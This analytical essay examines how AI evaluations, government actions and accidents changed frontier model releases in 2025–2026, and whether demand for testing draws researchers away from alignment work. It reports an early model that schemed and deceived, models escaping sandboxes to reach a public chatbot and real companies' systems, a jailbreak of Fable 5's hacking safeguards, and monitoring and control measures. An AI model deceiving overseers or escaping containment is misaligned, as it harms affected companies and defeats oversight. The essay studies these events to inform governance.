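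Leicht, who supports evaluations, worries instead that each time a developer publishes an alarming result and releases the model anyway, people get more used to doing nothing. If the result does show serious danger, evaluators should be demanding that the company stop. If it only shows where the technology is heading, the dramatic publicity is misleading. When a truly dangerous model appears, sceptics will be able to say that evaluators also worried about OpenAI's o1, which came out anyway and did no great harm.

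Leicht wants evaluations to end in a recommendation, anywhere from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". Evaluators could make the recommendation themselves, or a neutral body could combine their findings. Whoever makes it should specify whether a result concerns the current model or future ones, so that people can check later whether the warning was right.

### Outside tests that changed a release

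In at least five publicly documented cases through early December 2026, an outside test or a government's concern about a model's abilities seems to have changed a release or a product already released.

| Model | Finding or concern | Who decided | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo found that an early version schemed and deceived at high rates | Anthropic | Anthropic released a later version |
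| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | The US testing centre found two security flaws | OpenAI | OpenAI fixed the flaws |
| Gemini | FAR.AI found that it would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence | Google | Google made it comply much less often |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities | US Commerce Department | Both models went offline, Fable 5 for 19 days |
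| GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 | Officials worried about its cyber capabilities but published no result | The White House asked and OpenAI agreed | General release came about two weeks after a limited one |

The list can't be complete, because a company that delays a model after a bad test may never mention it. A company may also delay a model for commercial reasons and say it did so for safety.

In the Opus 4 case, Apollo did what Leicht recommends by advising Anthropic not to release the early version, even internally. According to the model's system card, Anthropic largely fixed the problem before releasing the final version. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have released the early version without Apollo's advice.

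The ChatGPT Agent and Gemini cases are less dramatic but may be more typical. In each, the testers found a specific fault that the developer could repair without withdrawing a product.

#### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The strongest evidence that a finding can take a model off the market dates from June 2026, but the finding did not come from an evaluator. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private groups and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking skills, and Anthropic released the model.

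Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a narrower method of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, Miami Herald (2026) reported. They gave their report to the Commerce Department on 12 June. Within hours, the department barred foreign nationals, including those living in the US and those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the ban the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

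Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company said the technique had exposed a few simple, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, a security expert with whom Anthropic had shared the Amazon report, also thought the response went far beyond the findings.

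The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again in late June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had worked with officials to train a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

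This was a very large change in response to a small piece of evidence. If Anthropic is right that the technique enabled only routine security work, the shutdown made the public little safer. The promise of early access may matter more. The case also partly supports Leicht's worry, because no one had agreed what the results of thousands of hours of organised testing should lead to, and officials improvised when they became alarmed.

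#### GPT-5.6

Less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Fortune (2026) linked the request to officials' concern about the hacking abilities of recent models from both companies.

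OpenAI agreed, though it said this was not its preferred way to release models. The Commerce Department's testing centre then ran more tests while the company's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a source who said the government had given the "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that companies alone decide when to release their models and that the president's June order rules out compulsory licensing.

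Both accounts could be true. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait for approval, but the government had just forced a competitor's best models off the market. The testing centre published no results for GPT-5.6, so outsiders can't tell whether its tests affected the release that officials agreed to.

### When a company's own tests raise the alarm

Internal tests have had clearer effects. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in its unreleased Astra model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this judgment to expert assessments and to evaluations from the previous few days. The company paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning for dangerous actions wherever Astra worked as an agent.

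OpenAI could act this quickly because it had already written down what a "Critical" result would require. Its framework also called for caution under uncertainty, so staff could restrict Astra without first proving it was dangerous. A government could write the same presumption into law.

The framework still leaves the decision to OpenAI. An internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Astra's phased release began on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning. The tests changed how OpenAI built, guarded and released the model but delayed it only briefly.

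At the end of September, OpenAI decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). This is a better example of a company giving up a product it could have sold, although OpenAI set the bar and judged whether the model met it.

Companies can also disagree about what their evidence requires them to do, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in August over whether to pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", Axios reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Each had reasons to look responsible and to avoid falling behind.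 A regulator with a common standard could at least have asked both the same questions.

### Changes that followed accidents

Accidents led to faster and broader changes than most test results did. Immediately after its agents breached Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on any task where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume. Some workloads restarted fairly quickly, but many of those involving Astra were still on hold in mid-August.

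OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and postponed its largest planned run. The company also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools. Automated detectors look for suspicious activity and pass it to more sophisticated systems. When the most serious kind of alert reaches staff, they are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

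The effects of the breach and the Astra tests are hard to separate, because OpenAI gave both as reasons for slowing down, along with rapid progress in its own research. The order of events helps a little, since the first restrictions came straight after the breach, before OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI then added stricter rules for Astra in particular because of the tests.

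One incident triggered the September pause. On 20 September, a research model was doing a search task in training and was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a computer can look up, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company's kill switch failed.

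OpenAI stopped the run and said it would not restart it. The company then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The safety case for the run had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the incident exposed a gap in the controls behind that assumption. Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, and frontier training now runs without live internet access.

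An evaluation might have found the same gap earlier, but its result would have been easier to dispute, because someone could have argued that the test was unrealistic or that monitoring would stop a real escape. Once a model had got out, nobody could defend the assumption. The safety case helped because OpenAI had stated in advance what had to be true for the run to be safe.

Evaluations can also cause accidents. In July and August, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs from its cyber evaluations and disclosed three cases in which models had escaped from test environments. An outside partner had misconfigured the barriers between its tests and the internet. The models scanned public addresses and reached real companies' systems, and a malicious package ended up in a public library of Python software. Two of the affected companies didn't notice until Anthropic told them. 北京商报 reports that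 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. No score from those evaluations would probably have affected the company's staffing as much.

These escapes also undermine one of Apollo's less discussed assumptions, that developers have somewhere safe to build and keep a model before anyone audits it. An audit just before release comes too late if the model can do harm during training. Outside evaluators need to examine how companies contain models during development, and need secure premises of their own.

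### Which of Alfour's claims still hold

#### The missing rules

The EU, California and New York now have relevant laws, so Alfour's claim that there are no relevant regulations is out of date. But neither California nor New York requires an outside audit, and the EU's AI Office has not publicly used its power to restrict a model. In all three places, the developer largely decides which evaluation results would be bad enough for it to stop.

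Apollo's second assumption is therefore still mostly unmet. None of these laws specifies a test result that would automatically stop a release. China does require public chatbots to pass a security assessment, but it mainly checks for forbidden content. The US government showed in June that it could force a model offline at short notice, but it used a trade law written for other purposes. Anthropic says it supports a government power to block unsafe models if the process is set out in law, transparent and based on technical facts.

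Alfour's statement that no outside finding had ever constrained a model is no longer true either, since one did in the Fable 5 case. But a commercial partner found the problem, so the case is little evidence that the evaluators he criticises have such influence. There is still no public case in which METR, Apollo or the British institute forced a developer to withdraw a model it wanted to sell.

Alfour's claim that evaluations take effort away from regulation is harder to test. The three main bills in Congress all rely on outside or government testing, which supports the reply that evaluators make stricter law easier to write. OpenAI also wants mandatory national rules based on models' capabilities, and it supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Alfour could reasonably answer that companies like these proposals because testing would restrict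 them less than a ban. If a ban is the right goal, evaluators may well have made it less likely by offering politicians a milder option.

#### The burden of proof

The same tests could serve a law that allows every release unless a test finds danger, or one that forbids every release until the developer shows that the model is safe. Alfour's real objection is to the first kind of law, and the EU has moved some way from it. The Code makes a company justify its claim that a model's risks are acceptable, although the company judges that claim first.

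Alfour is still right about most of the world. In a country without rules that require testing, a developer can release a model that nobody has tested. When outsiders do test a model and find nothing wrong, that usually counts in favour of release, even though UK evaluators stress that they never certify a system as safe. The replies to Alfour are also correct that in a democracy, somebody has to persuade legislators before the rules can change. Evidence from evaluations can help, but accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have done more to make companies accept restrictions in 2026.

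#### Dependence on developers

Alfour's claim about access has held up best. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The institute has the backing of a national government and more money and staff than any non-profit evaluator, but it still couldn't make the companies provide their models. It has since published results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so the refusal evidently wasn't permanent, but granting access was also the companies' choice.

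The US government is now in a stronger position because developers know what happened to Fable 5. Government testers may get early access to models for as long as companies fear another order. Private evaluators gain little from this, since they can't threaten developers with export controls.

Alfour's point about former colleagues is weaker. Most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, so a rule against hiring them would leave evaluators less able to find problems. Apollo thought that evaluators would be less tempted to please developers if regulators chose the auditors. This would do more for independence than excluding experienced staff, and it would give evaluators who advised against a release some protection from the developer.

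## Does demand for measurement displace longer-horizon alignment work?

If evaluations rarely stop a release, some of the people who run them might do more good in alignment research. Critics often complain that alignment is losing out to testing. They may mean that alignment's share of safety research has fallen, that fewer people do it than before, or that fewer people do it than would if governments had never wanted tests. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false. *Displacement* refers to the third claim and means the alignment work that people would have done if the same researchers or money had not gone to evaluation.

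### The arithmetic

Let *T* be the number of safety researchers and *s* the share of them in evaluation. If everyone else works on alignment, the number of alignment researchers is

*A* = (1 − *s*)*T*

The earlier funding example can also be applied to people instead of dollars. If *T* grows from 100 to 200 while *s* rises from 5 to 30 per cent, the number of evaluators rises from 5 to 60, and the number of alignment researchers rises by 45, from 95 to 140, even though their share of the total falls.

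Displacement depends on what the 55 additional evaluators would have done instead. If a fifth of them would have gone into alignment, evaluation has displaced 11 alignment researchers, and there would otherwise have been 151 people in alignment. The other 44 might have worked for banks or software companies, so hiring them as evaluators did not reduce the number of alignment researchers.

Demand for tests can also bring people into alignment, and the 140 already includes any who came this way. Suppose 20 of them came because a government that had become interested in AI risk funded their research. Without that interest, there would have been 140 + 11 − 20 = 131 alignment researchers, so alignment would have gained 9 people overall even though evaluation displaced 11.

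Rough staff estimates for the real field suggest that the number of alignment researchers has risen. The field had an estimated 300 technical safety staff in 2022 and 620 in 2025, of whom 100 worked at the three main evaluation organisations. Even if nobody worked on evaluation in 2022, the rest of the field would have shrunk only if more than 220 of the other 520 were also evaluators. Developers do employ evaluators, but probably not that many.

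Longer-horizon research could still have declined, because *A* also includes people who improve the training of today's models. If the longer-horizon share of alignment researchers in the example fell from 40 to 25 per cent, their number would drop from 38 to 35 even as the total number of alignment researchers grew by almost half. Nobody has measured the actual share. A reader who commented on a strategy document from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment. If 2 of the 11 displaced researchers came from a group that small, the group would lose between a tenth and a fifth of its members, but the totals for the field would barely change.

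### Why tests could draw people away

A graduate who wants to work on AI safety can apply for advertised jobs at evaluators, developers and a government institute, but a theorist often has to write a research plan and then find a donor to fund it. Abram Demski worked at MIRI on *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to hold beliefs and pursue goals, until MIRI closed the team in 2024. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski 2024) reports that more than a month later he was out of work and had not secured funding. The decision process, and then the search for grants and jobs, had also taken up much of his research time that year. A younger theorist in the same position might sensibly take a job testing models.

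Evaluation also competes with alignment research for a few senior people. Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training models on human preferences and led alignment research at OpenAI before he joined the US government's testing centre. According to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he has joined, his work at the centre has included evaluating frontier models for abilities that matter to national security. Few people are better qualified to start a new alignment programme. But the Alignment Research Center, which he founded, began the project that became METR before any government asked for such tests, so official demand can't be the only reason for his interest in them.

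When a senior researcher leaves alignment, the field can lose more than one person's work. If 2 of the 11 displaced researchers would each have brought in four newcomers, and those newcomers now do something else, alignment loses 19 people rather than 11.

Visible results matter for careers too. An evaluator can produce a finding with every new model, which a hiring committee can read in the developer's system card, while a theorist may spend three years on a conjecture that turns out to be false. Resolution, a non-profit for alignment research founded in June 2026, chose to stay independent of AI companies partly for this reason. Its founders think most safety research in those companies has collapsed into too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that a researcher who joins to try something else will struggle to resist more urgent work. They worry the same could happen at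 Resolution.

Resolution wants to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, so it has an interest in portraying its competitors' research as narrow. But one of its founders, Geoffrey Irving, has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he attributes the narrowness to cultural preferences, some groupthink, and companies' tendency to favour research that needs their own models and computing power, and he doesn't mention regulation.

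### Problems that officials can't see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, argues that safety researchers may be wrong to work on problems that officials and executives already understand. Dai calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while it remains unsolved. An *illegible* problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may allow the release anyway.

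A chatbot that helps people make biological weapons is a legible problem. Wei Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), lists some that he considers much less legible. One is that AI systems that help with safety research may lead people into catastrophic errors unless they are good at philosophy. Another is that advanced AI systems could coordinate so well that resources and power become concentrated in very few hands.

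Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems, meaning those that leaders can easily see, has low or even negative value for preventing extinction. If a company will release its next model only after problem X is solved, a researcher who solves X brings the release forward and leaves less time for anyone to notice problem Y, which the company has never heard of. Dai considers making an illegible problem legible almost as good as solving it. He also thinks researchers and funders are more likely to overlook illegible problems, which therefore remain neglected.

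Policymakers can recognize a problem without having a simple, reliable way to measure it. Power-seeking by AI, for example, is now fairly legible in Wei Dai's sense, since the EU's Code of Practice names it, but no official has such a measure.

Several readers doubted that leaders would stop for a problem just because they could see it. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Wei Dai answered that his argument would then apply to whichever problems do hold up a release. Events in 2026 partly support Dai, since OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. But the original Astra went from a "Critical" warning to a phased release in less than four weeks. If solving a legible problem lets a company release a model a month sooner, there is a month less to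 work on the illegible ones, which is a modest loss if the solution prevents an epidemic.

Effective regulation would strengthen Wei Dai's argument. If a law blocks a release until certain risks are acceptable, a company can proceed once it has dealt with those risks. One comment under the post adds that a safety organisation should consider moving to another problem once its current one becomes legible. Public contracts encourage the opposite, because an agency is most likely to fund work on a problem just after learning to recognise it.

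Another reader objected that problems also become easier to solve as they become legible, because researchers can produce the failure in a real model, try a remedy and see whether it works. Evaluation awareness, for example, was mostly a theoretical worry a few years ago, and researchers can now measure it and suppress some of the internal patterns associated with it. The same reader thought that some legible problems don't delay releases. Anthropic would be unlikely to delay a model because the document describing its intended character was mediocre, so a philosopher who improved that document would make the model better without hastening its release.

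Wei Dai also recalls a counterargument, which he attributes to Christiano, that progress on an obscure problem may first require progress on a more visible one. For instance, researchers who want to supervise superhuman systems may need to learn how to train current ones. Wei Dai's distinction therefore helps explain why funders might overlook some problems, but it is a weaker reason to neglect the visible ones. Officials who want to correct the imbalance could reserve part of a research budget for proposals that don't fit any risk on their list.

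### How measurement can help alignment

Testing gives alignment researchers information they can't get by reasoning alone. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to deceive less and found through testing that covert actions had become about 30 times rarer but hadn't disappeared. A theorist with a proposal for making models honest can use the same kind of test to find out where the proposal fails.

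*Building technology to drive AI governance* urges people with strong technical skills to work on measurement rather than on lobbying or on alignment research that ignores governance. The essay comes from Transluce, a research group that builds tools for examining AI systems. It argues that commercial pressure may lead a company to neglect a safety technique, but that outsiders can change the company's incentives if they can measure its behaviour. For example, infrared imaging from space made methane leaks visible, and the EU now requires satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. Similarly, a device that simulates road resistance gave American regulators repeatable measurements of fuel efficiency, which made national standards possible.

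Transluce is looking for people with these skills, and its comparison with climate policy supports measurement less than its essay suggests. Transluce names cheap wind and solar power as probably the largest cause of lower carbon emissions. Satellites could show who was polluting, but cutting emissions still required a cleaner way to make electricity. Transluce treats cheap evaluation as the equivalent for AI, but a closer one would be an alignment method that works and costs little, which a regulator could then require. Transluce is more convincing about labour, because it reports that measurement is itself short of people and that METR often spends months of staff time on a single set of tests.

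Governments concerned about AI risk have also funded alignment research directly, mainly through Britain's Alignment Project, and have given researchers somewhere to learn. Irving recommends the UK's AI Security Institute to people early in their careers because they can do technical safety research there under experienced leaders. Several of those leaders have now left to do alignment research full-time at Resolution. Its founding team includes Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist, and Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the institute's alignment team. They joined researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

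The 40 to 80 alignment researchers won't all be additional, because some will come from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, where they were already doing such work. Resolution also doesn't plan to train people who still need a lot of mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that a shortage of experienced researchers makes it hard for funders to support new organisations, and that Resolution's recruitment may make the shortage worse.

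#### If advanced AI arrives soon

The case for near-term work depends partly on how soon dangerously advanced AI arrives. Suppose a theoretical programme needs six years and has a 10 per cent chance of success. If there is a 40 per cent chance that such AI takes longer than six years to arrive, the programme has a 4 per cent chance of succeeding in time. A better test for deception might take one year and have a 50 per cent chance of success. If there is a 95 per cent chance that such AI takes longer than a year to arrive, the test has a 47.5 per cent chance of succeeding in time. The theoretical programme is then the better choice only if its success would be worth at least about 12 times as much as the test's.

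Someone who thinks current methods will fail completely on superhuman systems could easily accept that ratio. In the podcast interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving says he expects superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, yet he still prefers neglected theoretical approaches. Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up its research. If that cut the six years to two, and there were an 80 per cent chance of having two years, the theory would have an 8 per cent chance of succeeding in time. It would then need to be worth only about six times as much as the test. Resolution's founders admit they aren't confident automation will work in time.

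Some people wouldn't consider displaced alignment work a loss. Stephen Casper, a researcher who is joining Harvard's school of government, told the podcaster Liron Shapira that he would prefer less alignment research. He is more worried about a handful of companies controlling extremely powerful AI than about a system escaping control, and he wants taxes and regulation to restrain those companies. MIRI's Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky fear extinction far more than Casper does, but both think humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence.

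### Which changes came before the demand

If longer-horizon research declined before regulators demanded tests, that demand can't have caused the decline. The best-known changes are below, with their dates and stated reasons.

| Change | Date | Reason given | Official demand for tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI stops focusing on research it began in 2017 | December 2020 | Its leaders had lost hope in the research | Almost none |
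| Agent foundations becomes less active | After 2021 | No single statement | Almost none |
| MIRI puts policy and communications first | 2023, announced January 2024 | Too little time for alignment, more hope for government action | New institutes and voluntary testing |
| OpenAI dissolves its Superalignment team | May 2024 | Its co-leader cites the company's priorities and a lack of computing power | Voluntary testing and commitments |
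| Google DeepMind's interpretability team changes its approach | December 2025 | More capable models and disappointment | EU duties in effect |

In the public dataset used above to count grants, the list of agent foundations events thins out after 2021, with MIRI's change of direction in 2024 as the only later entry. The list includes only what its compiler happened to collect, so it can't show how many people were working in the field. Still, the AI Act seems an unlikely cause of the drop, because the European Commission had only just proposed it in 2021 and the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The compiler's explanation is that large language models had made experiments look more useful to donors than abstract theory.

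Donors' losses may also have hurt speculative research. The charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had announced plans to give away about $160 million. The dataset includes $18.7 million that the fund gave to AI safety before the exchange collapsed in November 2022. Some recipients then had to return their grants.

#### MIRI's change of mission

MIRI has changed direction several times. Its founders started it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and it turned to alignment around 2003. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and began a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In December 2020, Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort.

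According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), MIRI made its next change because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public and politicians had been more receptive to warnings about extinction than it expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes a new hope that governments might agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. Political interest therefore helped draw MIRI away from alignment research. But MIRI's communications strategy (MIRI, 2024) explains that it wanted a worldwide shutdown, which is very different from helping companies pass tests.

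MIRI's agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024 to work independently. According to MIRI's newsletter that month (2024), Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly doubtful that such work could produce significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as a separate group with its own restricted funding. In the same newsletter, MIRI reported that its Technical Governance Team had commented on NIST's draft documents about managing AI risk. MIRI was now spending some of its time on regulators' questions, but its leaders had come to doubt the research it was giving up.

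#### The end of Superalignment

OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out within four years how to align AI systems smarter than people, and publicly pledged 20 per cent of its computing resources to the effort. Lawfare points out that this was a serious promise from a company whose main expense is computing power.

Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time". He also said his team had been struggling to get the computing power it needed. Sutskever made no such complaint and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. OpenAI folded the remaining team into its wider research.

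Nothing in these accounts suggests that compliance work took staff or computing power from the team. Leike went to Anthropic the same month to continue similar research, so OpenAI's decision moved part of the programme to a competitor. There was official pressure at the time, and days after the decision OpenAI and 15 other companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds. A company short of computing power might prefer safety work that helped it keep such a promise, but there is no evidence that this influenced OpenAI.

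#### The limits of timing

Researchers can also turn to more measurable work soon after a regulation takes effect, as its critics might predict, but for unrelated reasons. In December 2025, four months after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would no longer pursue a complete understanding of models. It would instead work on more immediate problems and check its progress on measurable tasks, according to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes the change to the team's disappointment with its earlier approach and to the arrival of far more capable models, which had made new questions possible to study. Nanda was influenced in part by Anthropic's use of interpretability to examine test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluation may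 therefore have influenced the change by offering a good scientific problem, without a regulator's involvement.

The timing of a decline also can't show why a subject fails to recover. Official demand didn't cause agent foundations to decline in 2021, but since 2023 it may have attracted some of the newcomers who would otherwise have revived the field.

### Researchers who changed direction

No researcher appears to have said publicly that a law or a funder's call for proposals drew them away from longer-horizon alignment work. The closest case is that of the head of a safety organisation, who suggested in 2024 that evaluations might do more harm than good because no company had ever been required to act on an outside test. Two years later the organisation was conducting evaluations for the AI Act, and its head said the reason was the Act's legal force.

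However, that person had already left technical research for policy. They had no convincing answer when someone at a workshop in Paris asked what the point of interpretability was. They then worked backwards from possible catastrophes and couldn't see how the research would help prevent any of them. The AI Act later shifted a policy organisation towards testing, so on this account the Act displaced policy work, if anything.

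In a dissenting note to MIRI's 2024 strategy, Lisa Thiergart, then at the institute, argued that it should keep a substantial focus on research but direct more of it towards "technical work which can support regulatory efforts", such as safety standards. She thought that the agent foundations team's experience could help produce theoretical frameworks for this, and that working out how to regulate using metrics was a priority for at least a year or two. MIRI chose to focus on public communication and policy instead. Her proposal might have kept some theorists employed, but they would have been working on questions that regulators had chosen.

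Organisations that already did evaluations are more open about following demand. Apollo Research (2026) cited "quickly growing market demand" for its safety research and evaluations when it became a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) in January 2026. It also set up a product team, which would start with tools for monitoring AI agents. Four months later, *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced a Washington office in response to much greater interest from the US government. Apollo says it is also investing more in research. Alfour notes that two of Apollo's co-founders have moved to the interpretability company Goodfire. Researchers whose employer concentrates on evaluation can therefore sometimes continue other work elsewhere.

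Irving's career is the best-documented case of someone moving in both directions. When he left DeepMind for the UK institute, he thought he was setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy. He later called this "a bad take", because he found much more room for independent research than expected. At first, about 80 per cent of his technical advice concerned safety cases. By the end, about 20 per cent concerned alignment, and the rest was spread across most of the institute's research teams. Government work probably took some of his time from alignment, but it also put him in charge of alignment researchers and led to a new organisation devoted to alignment.

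Established researchers who change agendas can explain why in public. Displacement may be more common among newcomers, who leave no such record. For example, a student who would have enjoyed working on learning theory might take a two-year contract to write cyber tests instead. Since she had no earlier agenda to leave, nobody would ask her to explain the choice.

### How to tell displacement from growth

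The simplest test would be to ask evaluators what other work they could have done. A survey of 100 evaluators hired since 2023 could record their previous research, their other job offers and which of those they would have accepted. If 20 would have taken a job in longer-horizon alignment, the displacement rate would be 20 per cent, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The survey should also ask alignment researchers whether a government programme brought them into the field, because counting only the losses would overstate displacement.

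People are often wrong about what they would have done otherwise, so employers could measure displacement by comparing applicants they hired with those they narrowly rejected. Suppose evaluation organisations hire 50 of 100 similar finalists. Two years later, 5 of the 50 hired work on alignment, compared with 20 of the 50 rejected. The hiring would have drawn about 15 people away from alignment, or 30 per cent of those hired. If most of the rejected applicants had gone to ordinary technology companies, the hiring would have added people to safety research.

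Funders could do something similar with rejected proposals. The Alignment Project could easily identify its strongest unsuccessful applicants and check whether they abandon the research for lack of money. If they do, another grant programme would help. If funded projects can't find anyone to hire because suitable people work for evaluators, more grants will mostly raise salaries. Demski's search for funding in 2024 suggests a shortage of money for theorists, whereas Resolution described a shortage of experienced people in 2026. Both could be true, since a mathematician who can't get a grant may not be someone a funder would trust to lead a new organisation.

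Political reversals could also help show whether measurement displaces alignment work. When American officials lost interest in fairness and misinformation in 2025, some specialists had to find other work, but nobody seems to have tracked where they went. If demand for capability tests fell in the same way, researchers could record where evaluators who lost their jobs worked next. A move into alignment would suggest that testing had kept them from that work, while a move to ordinary software companies would suggest that it had kept them in safety research.

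Few enough people do longer-horizon alignment work that someone could track them individually. They could list everyone who published on agent foundations, learning theory for alignment or similar subjects before 2023, find out what each person does now, and ask those who stopped why they did. A few dozen short interviews would provide more evidence about displacement than another count of the field's grants.
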